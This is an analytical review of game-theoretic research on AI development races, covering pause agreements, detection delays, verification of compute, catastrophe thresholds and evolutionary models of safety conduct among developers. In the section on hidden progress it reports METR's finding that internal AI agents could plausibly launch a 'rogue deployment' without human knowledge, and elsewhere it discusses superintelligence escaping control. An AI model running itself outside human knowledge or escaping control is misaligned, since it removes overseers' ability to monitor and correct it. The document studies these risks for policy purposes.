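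Above the upper cutoff, firms can still pace when progress is hidden, but they can also race. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag when the firms are level and neither can see the other's current work. A firm that slows down alone then makes nobody safer, because its rival still sets the frontier.

In practice, detection also depends on luck. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop for good but whose rivals learn of it only after a random delay. In this model, the danger comes only from pushing the frontier further, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. If the average delay is too long, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, because the first firm to stop would lose ground for too long before its rival followed. In one example with a discount rate of 10 percent per unit of time, this happens when the average delay is longer than 15 units.

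Faster news does not always help. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. If the average delay is slightly more than 2.3 units, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever. If the delay is between about 2.3 and 0.56 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. The delay is then short enough that each firm keeps going until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below 0.56, news travels fast enough for a firm to risk stopping first, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore rule out restraint between distrustful developers before a larger one made it possible again.

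### A response window that shrinks

The time available to respond to a violation can shorten even while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

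During the pause, however, both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in Gan's example. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and to 5.7 months after two. A monitoring system that takes ten months to discover a breach would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, even though the capability gap had not changed.

Monitoring also has to cost less than the agreement gains each country. In Gan's game, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances and its rival doesn't respond. If the rival detects the cheating in time, it restarts development and the cheater's payoff falls to 1. Once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 percent, the expected payoff from cheating is no better than the 2.5 from complying. As the time available for detection shortens, reaching 32 percent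 requires more intensive monitoring, and its cost uses up the 1.5 that each country gains from the agreement.

With Gan's numbers, the two countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it at the start of the pause would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

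Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. Deterrence in his sense also falls well short of prevention, since at the minimum level of monitoring a country that cheated would still succeed about 68 percent of the time. The clock matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In his calibration, even a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause, with no response from the leader, does not reach the final milestone first. The leader retakes the lead after restarting.

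### What could shorten the lag

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, for instance by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation that follows a company's research from within. Their example is METR, an independent group that tests advanced AI systems and has already done part of this work. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), its staff gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. METR used this access to produce its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whole companies instead of single models. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, independently of public releases.

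An evaluator learns on each visit what a company has built since the last one, so the lag depends on how often the visits take place and how quickly the results are published. METR published its findings for February and March on 19 May, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the next exercise as running from August to October. A company that sped up in April could have gone unnoticed for months. The evaluator also has to be able to share what it learns, because competitors can't respond to progress that is kept confidential from them.

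Access to a company's staff and models would be harder to arrange between countries that do not trust each other, so proposals concentrate on computing power. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that chips are physical objects and therefore easier to control than data or algorithms. Satellite images and intelligence work can reveal large investments in data centres and power supply, but they do not reliably show what the chips are computing, so a state has to help others check its compliance. One scheme would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and add a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, to analyse sensitive evidence without disclosing it.

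Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. This timing matters for Gan's argument because a response window of less than a year leaves no time to build such a system after a pause has begun.

Different kinds of evidence would also arrive at different times. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists three things governments would need to know: where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do. A large shipment of chips could give warning before training begins, but the finished system can be tested only afterwards. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers agreements with a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible and inspectors must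 verify all use. The paper covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether a country could break such an agreement with consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. Harack and colleagues assume a harder case, in which developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors could not check only the largest sites.

No single check is reliable enough, so proposals for verifying AI agreements combine several. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification for large-scale development and deployment.

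The need for secrecy may be a greater obstacle to agreements than the resources monitoring requires. The openness that proves compliance can also expose a state's secrets and weaken its security, which Harack and colleagues call the central political challenge for some agreements. Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring and omits this security risk, so his agreements may be harder to reach in practice than his analysis suggests. Harack (2026) later argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or firms to reveal their secrets.

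### Why openness helps here and hurts elsewhere

Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take more risk when they know how capable their rivals are. The results differ partly because teams in the older model can't respond to what their rivals do. Without such responses, Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a similarly bleak result. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm whose rival never found out that it was racing would get 0.417, more than the 0.4 from pacing, so firms would stop holding back.

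The two models also differ in what developers learn from seeing each other's capability. In the older model, chance determines capability, so a developer learns how strong its rival is but nothing about its intentions. In the newer one, capability is the sum of past speeds, so a developer can tell whether its rival has kept to the pace.

The effect of a close rival also depends on the prize. If the winner takes everything, a close rival is a threat, and the leader cuts safety to stay in front. But the leader loses less by waiting for a close rival when both firms go on earning, so a leader with a lead of 0.1 needs less confidence in its rival than one with a lead of 0.2. Openness about capabilities is therefore most likely to backfire when developers expect one decisive finish and have no time left to react to each other.

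An evaluator might avoid some of this danger by reporting only whether each company is keeping within an agreed limit, not how strong its systems are. But a company known to be working right at the limit would still reveal its capability.

### What the two-firm model leaves out

With more than two developers, a single one that races past the threshold puts all the others at risk, however many of them hold back. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh argue that if firms can observe each other perfectly, their upper limit on how far competition pushes the frontier holds for any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop and that the last firm left will prefer to stop too. They do not extend this argument to delayed detection or to firms that might never stop.

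Safety also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If a firm that paced moved its researchers into safety work, *g* would rise and pacing would become easier to sustain. A race that drew people away from safety would have the opposite effect. Gan's results suggest the difference could be considerable, since his agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9 when both countries commit to matching safety research and can verify it.

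The model of hidden progress assumes that internal systems pose no danger before release. METR cast doubt on this when it concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. If internal systems are dangerous, a firm that races in secret bears some of the risk before it earns anything, which makes cheating less attractive. But a rival that detects the cheating within the critical lag may still be too late to prevent the harm.

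The most demanding assumption may be that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose one puts it at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. The first would gladly pace, but the second expects 0.417 from racing and only 0.4 from pacing, so it will race. Inspectors in every data centre would not change that, because monitoring can show a developer what its rival is doing but not how dangerous the technology is.

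## How the lead, the prize and the fear of catastrophe change the game between states

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. Governments have more to fear, both from a disaster that kills their citizens and from a rival that wins and can then dictate terms. Roussel and colleagues weigh these two fears in a model of two states competing to build superintelligence. They conclude that pausing can be in a state's own interest if it fears catastrophe enough. How much fear is enough depends on the size of the prize, the role of luck and one state's lead over the other.

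### Racing or pausing

Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. Δ is the front-runner's lead over the laggard. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1, and technological uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck can override the lead. The cost of catastrophe, *C*, is measured relative to the value of a safe win, which is set to 1. At an enmity of 1, Armstrong and colleagues treated a disaster as no worse than losing to a rival, whereas here a catastrophe can be many times worse than losing.

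A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does. Both get −*C* if the winner loses control of its system. A winner that paused is always safe, while a winner that raced is safe with probability *s*, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 1 − *s*, or 0.15, on the same scale as the lead. So 1 − *s* is both the probability that a winner that raced loses control and the ground a state gains by racing alone.

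Mutual pausing in this model is closer to careful development than to a lasting ban. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence.

The appendix to the paper derives the lowest value of *C* at which each state prefers to pause. With *b* = (1 − *s*)/σ, the thresholds are:

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Front-runner** | *W*(1 − e⁻ᵇ)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 | *sW*(eᵇ − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 |
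| **Laggard** | *W*(1 − e⁻ᵇ)*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1 | *sW*(eᵇ − 1)*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1 |

A longer lead raises *P*, which lowers both of the leader's thresholds and raises both of the laggard's, so the leader becomes more willing to pause while the laggard becomes more eager to race.

### When the states are level

Suppose *W* = 1, so losing safely is worth nothing, and σ = 0.1. If the states are level, *P* is one half and both have the same thresholds, 1.59 against a pausing rival and 8.86 against a racing one.

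If *C* is below 1.59, each state races whatever the other does, because racing alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent, which is worth more than the added danger. Between 1.59 and 8.86, the states are in a trust dilemma. If they consider a catastrophe more than 8.86 times as bad as victory is good, each pauses whatever the other does. This threshold is high because a state that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning to 18 percent and still faces most of the danger from its rival.

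### When one state is ahead

With a lead of 0.2, the leader can pause and stay 0.05 ahead of a laggard that races. If *C* is 2, the laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. The leader still prefers to pause, which gives it 0.51 instead of 0.45. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". If *C* is 4, racing would give the laggard 0.09, less than the 0.12 it gets from pausing, so both states pause.

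The thresholds shift considerably with luck and the size of the prize:

| | Level: both race below | Level: both pause above | Lead of 0.2: both race below | Lead of 0.2: both pause above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.35 | 3.56 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 | 0.65 | 2.19 |

Between the two values in each pair, states that are level face a trust dilemma, but if one state leads by 0.2, it pauses and the other races.

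More uncertainty, meaning a higher σ, favours pausing because racing does less to improve a state's chance of winning. At σ = 0.2, a state that races alone against an equal wins 68 percent of the time instead of 82. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, one of the states always builds superintelligence, so σ is closer to luck than to uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, which is how they describe it. It is the reciprocal of the decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

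The paper associates mutual racing with near-parity, when the temptation to sprint is greatest, but its formulas give a more complicated result. In the table's first case, where *C* is 2, two states that are exactly level are in a trust dilemma and could both pause. Once one is more than about 0.03 ahead, the laggard races whatever happens, and the leader races too because its lead would not survive a pause. The leader pauses only when its lead passes about 0.17. A small lead is therefore worse than none if the level states would have trusted each other. The trust dilemma disappears altogether once the lead exceeds about 0.13.

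### How afraid are governments?

All of this depends on *C*, and governments act on their own estimate of it. Roussel and colleagues argue that this estimate is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed later that year, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. They think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than most people assume.

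This evidence shows that governments are concerned, but a threshold in *C* depends on how that concern compares with the value they place on supremacy. A government can come to worry more about losing control and value supremacy more over the same years. In July 2025, the White House called its AI action plan *Winning the Race*. A government also sacrifices far less by signing a declaration or founding an institute than by pausing, so neither act shows how it would choose if it had to give up a lead.

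The results also depend on the assumed danger of racing. At a 5 percent risk, close to the median forecast for human extinction that the paper cites, evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 race when their fear of catastrophe is below 2.93 and pause whatever the other does when it is above 5.16. A safer race is harder to prevent when fear is low, but the trust dilemma covers a narrower range because cutting corners gains less speed.

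### The case for racing to keep a lead

Those who want the United States to race emphasise the military advantage of winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would bring a military advantage comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons, and give those who have it "complete dominance over those who don't". *The Manhattan Trap* quotes this passage beside one from the same year by Dario Amodei, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI first.

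The argument's next step is that the rival will not stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists agree that it is safe. A commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment. An American moratorium, he wrote, would "hand an enormous advantage to China". On this view, a treaty is naive because a state would cheat if cheating could bring it lasting supremacy.

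Some proponents add that a lead improves safety, because a state far enough ahead can slow down near the end without being overtaken. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes the related argument that accelerating AGI development could increase strategic stability.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas give the safety argument some support. With *C* at 2 and *W* and σ as in the first case, the probability of catastrophe is 15 percent when the lead is 0.1 and both states race. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses and only a winning laggard can cause a catastrophe, so the probability falls to under 6 percent. With a lead of 0.3, it is below 3 percent. But the lead has to be larger than everything the laggard could gain by cutting corners, and the leader has to use it to slow down. The model also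 takes the lead as given. A state that has to race for years to open a lead runs risks on the way, and if it gets only 0.1 ahead, it may be worse off than if the two states were equal and trusted each other.

### Which game the states are in

The belief that China would race whatever the United States did describes a prisoner's dilemma only if the United States would also want to race when China held back. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the United States would want to do so. Their model is simpler than that of Roussel and colleagues, with two identical countries that each develop AGI at a baseline or an accelerated rate.

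The first country to succeed gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If both choose the same rate, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. Both countries pay an expected cost *c* as soon as either one accelerates. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, one country's payoffs are:

| | The rival stays at baseline | The rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
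| **Stay at baseline** | 6 | 4 − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | 8 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 2 and in a trust dilemma if it is above 2. In general, the dividing line is *c* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The paper's title names only one of these two games, although the paper predicts that the incentives will favour acceleration until both governments share an understanding of the risks and can verify restraint.

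However large *c* becomes, accelerating remains the better reply to a rival that accelerates, because *c* appears in both rows of the second column. This is the main difference from Roussel and colleagues' model, where a state that fears catastrophe enough pauses even if its rival races. In their model, a careful winner prevents the catastrophe, so one state's restraint makes everybody safer. In the RAND model, both countries bear the cost even if the careful one finishes first. This assumption suits dangers such as a war or an accident during development. If the main danger is that the first superintelligence escapes control, who builds it matters more, so Roussel and colleagues' assumption fits better.

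Cooperation is easier in the RAND model if AGI takes several rounds to arrive. Suppose each round has a 10 percent chance of producing AGI, intermediate products earn the same however the countries behave, and a country that accelerates does so alone for one round before its rival accelerates too and never stops. The cost needed to sustain restraint then falls from 2 to 0.2, because AGI has only a 10 percent chance of arriving while the cheater is ahead. If each round has a 50 percent chance, the cost must exceed 1. Countries that expect AGI soon may therefore break an agreement they would otherwise have kept.

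Both models assume that somebody builds the technology whatever the states choose. If mutual restraint meant that neither built it, the fear of losing would no longer count against an agreement. Take the present situation as 0, a safe victory as 1 and a catastrophe as −*k*. If one state races while the other holds back, and it is certain to win but has a probability *d* of causing disaster, racing is worth (1 − *d*) − *dk* to it. This is worse than mutual restraint, which is worth 0, once *d* exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). For a catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, the cutoff is 10 percent. How bad it would be to lose does not affect this cutoff, but it does affect how much trust each state needs before it dares to hold back.

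### The racers' own assumptions

*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that states face a trust dilemma, but it doesn't estimate any of these quantities. For the sake of argument, it accepts the assumptions behind the case for racing, including that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments put survival first. It then considers what else would follow from those assumptions.

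Pursuing a decisive advantage risks war, because such an advantage has to include the power to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. China or Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. The United States could avoid that danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know how far the project had got, or thought they could win. If they did not understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. They are unlikely to remain unaware of the progress of so large a project, and they would think they could win only if the race were so close that it left no time for safety. Rivals will keep up if they can steal the research, and will have more reason to attack if they cannot.

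The assumption also implies that losing control would be more dangerous and more likely. A system that could overpower every army would threaten its own makers if it escaped. Its capabilities would have to grow very fast to outrun all competitors, which would leave little time to adapt the methods for controlling it. Even a controlled system would give a handful of people in one company or agency overwhelming power over their own country, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

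The paper illustrates the game with payoffs of 10 for each state if both cooperate and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will, so verification could be far from perfect and still support cooperation.

Another example in the same paper has the opposite result. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if it abstains there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. If the United States considers Chinese supremacy as bad as human extinction, it builds. It would abstain only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. The example leaves out the dangers of war and domestic tyranny, which are among the harms of racing in the paper's wider argument. But the gap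 between 11 and 90 percent shows how much the case for restraint depends on those harms. It also shows why a trust dilemma may be of little practical help to two governments that have long been suspicious of each other.

A supporter of racing would do better to drop the claim that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage than to deny the dangers. If the military gains would be large but not overwhelming, rivals have less reason to attack and the makers of superintelligence have less to fear from it. The prize might still exceed the risk, and the game could still be a prisoner's dilemma.

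Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND, finds an equilibrium even worse than a race. In his basic game between the United States and China, each state does best to sabotage the other whatever the other does, even though cooperation brings the highest economic growth. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike all make the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repetition gives the countries a way to reward restraint. Conditions for cooperation appear in Root's game only when he adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest instead that the threat of sabotage could act as a deterrent.

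### The suicide region

A larger disaster need not deter anybody. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states on the verge of deploying AGI that is worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is not, both states lose *D*. When the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first gets

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the other gets −(1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. Deploying first beats coming second whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large *D* is. But deploying is worth more than nothing only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region".

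Suppose π is 0.8, *I* is 1 and *D* is 20. The region then covers values of *V* from 1.25 to 6.25. If *V* is 5, the state that deploys first expects to lose 1, but it would lose 4 by coming second, so it deploys. Doubling *D* raises the top of the region to 11.25 and leaves the bottom at 1.25. A greater danger therefore adds to the cases in which the states rush into a bad gamble, rather than holding them back.

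A state has more reason to race if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, deploying first lowers its expected loss by 2, which is more than the cost of deployment. It would then deploy to stop the rival even if AGI were worth nothing to it. If both states think their own system is safer, both will hurry, although at most one of them can be right.

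The best reply is that Tan compares deploying first only with coming second. With *V* at 5, both states would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then lose nothing. A state that trusted its rival to wait would also wait, which makes this a trust dilemma. The same cancellation occurs in the second column of the RAND table, where the rival has already decided to accelerate. Tan accepts the difference, arguing that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas once it is under way each side has to take the other's acceleration as given.

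As evidence that the states have reached that point, he notes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned of extinction, and that OpenAI dissolved a team working on long-term safety. Those facts fit the suicide region, but states would also speed up if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, if they were in a trust dilemma and expected the worst of each other, or if their governments did not believe the warnings.

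A serious but survivable accident would be more informative. Tan predicts that it would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, and might speed it up if each state blamed the other's standards. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, an accident that raised *C* from 1 to 2 could move two states that are level in the race from certain racing to a trust dilemma.

*D* also cancels out only if the risk is the same no matter who deploys or when. But Tan himself assumes that π rises with time spent on safety research. If one state's waiting leads its rival to deploy a safer system a year later, waiting lowers the danger to both, and *D* matters again.

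Tan proposes two ways to close the region. The first is to have each state post a deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys an uncertified system. The deposit would have to be 2*D* to match the harm to both states. Tan concedes that this is impossible for a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would still help. The second is to guarantee the loser part of the prize, about 44 percent in the example above. That is a lot to promise a rival, and it would take an enforceable treaty between governments that cannot agree to wait. Tan expects verification alone to calm the early stages of the race but set off a sprint near the end, when the state that is behind can see that its rival is about to finish.

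### Whether the prize is decisive

Supporters and critics of racing often share the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, challenges this assumption in ways that Roussel and colleagues, who include Dung, consider important. If the challenges are right, the case for racing is much weaker, even for somebody who thinks the technology is fairly safe. Lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves the fear of catastrophe that evenly matched states need before a mutual pause becomes possible. In the RAND example, halving the gap between first and second place halves the dividing line between the two games, from 2 to 1.

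There are practical reasons to doubt that being first is decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that if AI improves gradually and spreads through economies as earlier general technologies did, other states can keep up without being first. They may also be able to steal a finished model at little cost. Abraham and colleagues allow for a second-mover advantage, in which a laggard benefits from the leader's efforts, and cite evidence that China may prioritize spreading AI through its economy over building the most advanced systems. Most of these game-theoretic models describe a symmetric race, which does not fit two states that want different prizes.

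The main counterargument is that AI which automates its own research could turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close. A government cannot rule this out beforehand, so it may race for even a small chance of a decisive prize, much as another might pause because of a small chance of catastrophe. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy that does not require settling the question. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. These preparations would also reduce what a state stands to lose by coming second, which would make racing less tempting.

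## How safe and unsafe conduct spread among many developers

The states in Tan's and Roussel and colleagues' models work out their best choice in advance, so they have to know a lot about the risks and about each other. In evolutionary game theory, developers only need to copy what works. Each developer in a population follows a rule of conduct and gets a payoff that depends on the rules its rivals follow. Occasionally a developer compares its payoff with another's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to adopt the other's rule. A few developers switch at random. The rule with the highest payoff spreads until nearly everyone follows it, even if everyone would get a higher payoff by following a different one.

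### When the prize is near

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to AI. In its model, developers from a large population race in pairs for a prize *B*, which takes *W* rounds of safe work to reach. In each round the two also share a market worth *b*. A safe developer pays a cost *c* per round. An unsafe one pays nothing and works *s* times as fast, but with probability *p*ᵣ it suffers a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe: they start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

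The results depend on how far off the prize is. Han and colleagues call the regime early if the prize divided by the number of rounds in the race is much more than the market is worth per round, and late if it is much less. In their main example, the prize is 10,000 and the market is worth 4 per round. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize comes to 100 per round, which puts it in the early regime. If it takes a million, the prize comes to 0.01 per round, which puts it in the late regime.

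In the early regime, market income and safety costs hardly matter. The table shows one developer's payoff per round, as a share of *B*/*W*, if *s* is 1.5 and the risk of disaster is 60 percent.

| | The rival is safe | The rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the prize is worth 1, two safe developers finish together and get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer competing with a safe one wins the whole prize 1.5 times as fast but has only a 40 percent chance of keeping it, so its expected payoff is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the safe developer gets nothing. Two unsafe developers split that payoff and get 0.3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each developer does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, but both get more if both are safe than if both are unsafe.

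In general, two unsafe developers earn *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ)/2 each, which is less than the 1/2 they would earn by both being safe if

*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*.

A second threshold determines which conduct spreads. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a safe developer earns 1/4 on average and an unsafe one earns 3*s*(1 − *p*ᵣ)/4. The rule that does better in such an even mix is the one more likely to take over, so safe conduct spreads if

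*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* at 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, all developers would be better off safe, but unsafe conduct spreads. Conditionally safe developers don't change this, because an unsafe rival is already ahead by the time they respond.

The band contains both of the dilemmas that divide the other models. Up to a risk of 67 percent, a developer facing a safe rival does better by being unsafe, as in the table. Above 67 percent, it does better by being safe too, which makes the game a trust dilemma. Unsafe conduct still spreads until the risk reaches 78 percent, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing.

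### When rules help and when they backfire

Inside the risk band, a regulator who enforces safety raises every developer's payoff. Above it, developers already tend towards safety, so a rule mainly gets them there sooner. Below it, a rule can lower payoffs, which is harmful by the model's standard. At a risk of 10 percent, two unsafe developers earn 0.675 each, but they would earn only 0.5 each if a regulator made them both safe.

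The type of penalty also matters. Han and colleagues include a monitor who catches an unsafe developer with some probability in each round. A developer who is caught earns nothing from the market that round. This deters almost no developers in the early regime, because the market is worth 4 and the prize 100. Even taking away all later market income would not change the result. Regulators would have to target the prize or the speed that wins it.

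If the speed advantage *s* falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the band moves to between 17 and 72 percent. At a risk of 75 percent, safe conduct now spreads by itself. But at a risk of 25 percent, where developers were previously right to hurry, they still hurry even though it now leaves them worse off.

The lower edge of the band is less reliable than the upper one. Han and colleagues average payoffs over rounds, so finishing in two-thirds of the time counts as earning 1.5 times as much. If an earlier prize were worth no more than a later one, two unsafe developers would do worse than two safe ones at any level of risk, and the lower edge would be zero. Han and colleagues also measure welfare only by the developers' own payoffs, so counting harm to anyone else would lower the edge and shrink the range in which regulation backfires.

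More competitors widen the band from above. With *N* developers in each race, the upper edge is

1 − 1/(*N* *H*ₙ*s*), where *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*.

For five developers this is 94 percent, while the lower edge stays at 33 percent. One unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, by contrast, adding teams lowers safety because each team's own care matters less.

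The early band stays where it was even if a disaster also hits the safe developer. A safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize, so it has almost no earnings left to lose. But a catastrophe that killed people would take much more from it than income.

### When the prize is far off

In the late regime, developers live off the market, and monitoring matters a great deal. Suppose that *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1.5, that a monitor catches unsafe work half the time, and that the risk of disaster is 20 percent. The payoffs per round are then:

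| | The rival is safe | The rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 1.8 |
| **Unsafe** | 0.96 | 1.2 |

A developer earns more by being safe whatever its rival does, partly because it gets the whole market whenever the monitor catches an unsafe rival. But two unsafe developers would earn 1.2 each, compared with 1 each if both were safe. It is a prisoner's dilemma in reverse, where self-interest leads to too much caution. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators in this situation should encourage risk-taking, for instance by monitoring less.

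The same conduct can therefore call for opposite policies depending on how near the prize is, which is one of the things people disagree about most. The late result also depends on the same narrow measure of welfare and, without monitoring, on a questionable detail in how the formulas assign disaster risk. With the same market and cost but no monitor, conditionally safe developers take over when the risk of disaster exceeds 25 percent, although two unsafe developers would do better at risks up to 50 percent. But the formulas assign none of that risk to a conditionally safe developer with an unsafe rival, even though it is unsafe in nearly every round. If it bore the same risk as its rival, conditionally safe developers would take over only above 50 percent, and the excess caution between 25 and 50 percent would disappear.

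### Uneven networks

In this model, each developer is equally likely to race against, and copy, any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead simulates networks in which each developer races against its neighbours, adds up its payoffs from those races and sometimes copies a neighbour. It keeps only the always-safe and always-unsafe rules.

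Placing developers on a square grid with four neighbours each changed almost nothing, and eight neighbours made little difference. Scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many links and most developers have few, reduced unsafe conduct under almost all conditions. They narrowed the range of conditions in which an early race needs regulation but did not eliminate it.

The payoffs at a 60 percent risk may explain why hubs help safe conduct spread. An unsafe hub earns 0.6 from each safe neighbour at first, but only 0.3 from each once they imitate it. A safe hub whose neighbours imitate it earns 0.5 from each. Because a hub takes part in many races, its total payoff is large and its neighbours are likely to copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the improvement almost disappeared. A hub therefore needs a higher total payoff than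 its neighbours, as well as more links, for them to follow its example.

Making the best-connected developers act safely regardless of payoff sharply reduced unsafe conduct among the others within the early band. In the late regime, doing this to only the best-connected developer out of a thousand was usually enough to make the whole population safe, including in cases where the population would have earned more otherwise.

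Regulating only a few influential companies may work in a wide industry of small developers who look to a handful of large ones. It is less promising at the leading edge, where a few companies all compete with each other. Their network is close to complete, and complete networks did not ease the early dilemma in the simulations.

### The race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people to play a version of the race online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company and chose in every round between a safe move, which advanced it by 1 step, and an unsafe one, which advanced it by 1.5. In each round, both players earned 1 unit if both were safe and 2 units if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had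 a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The risk rose with the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. In the 60 percent treatment, for example, a winner that had made unsafe moves half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

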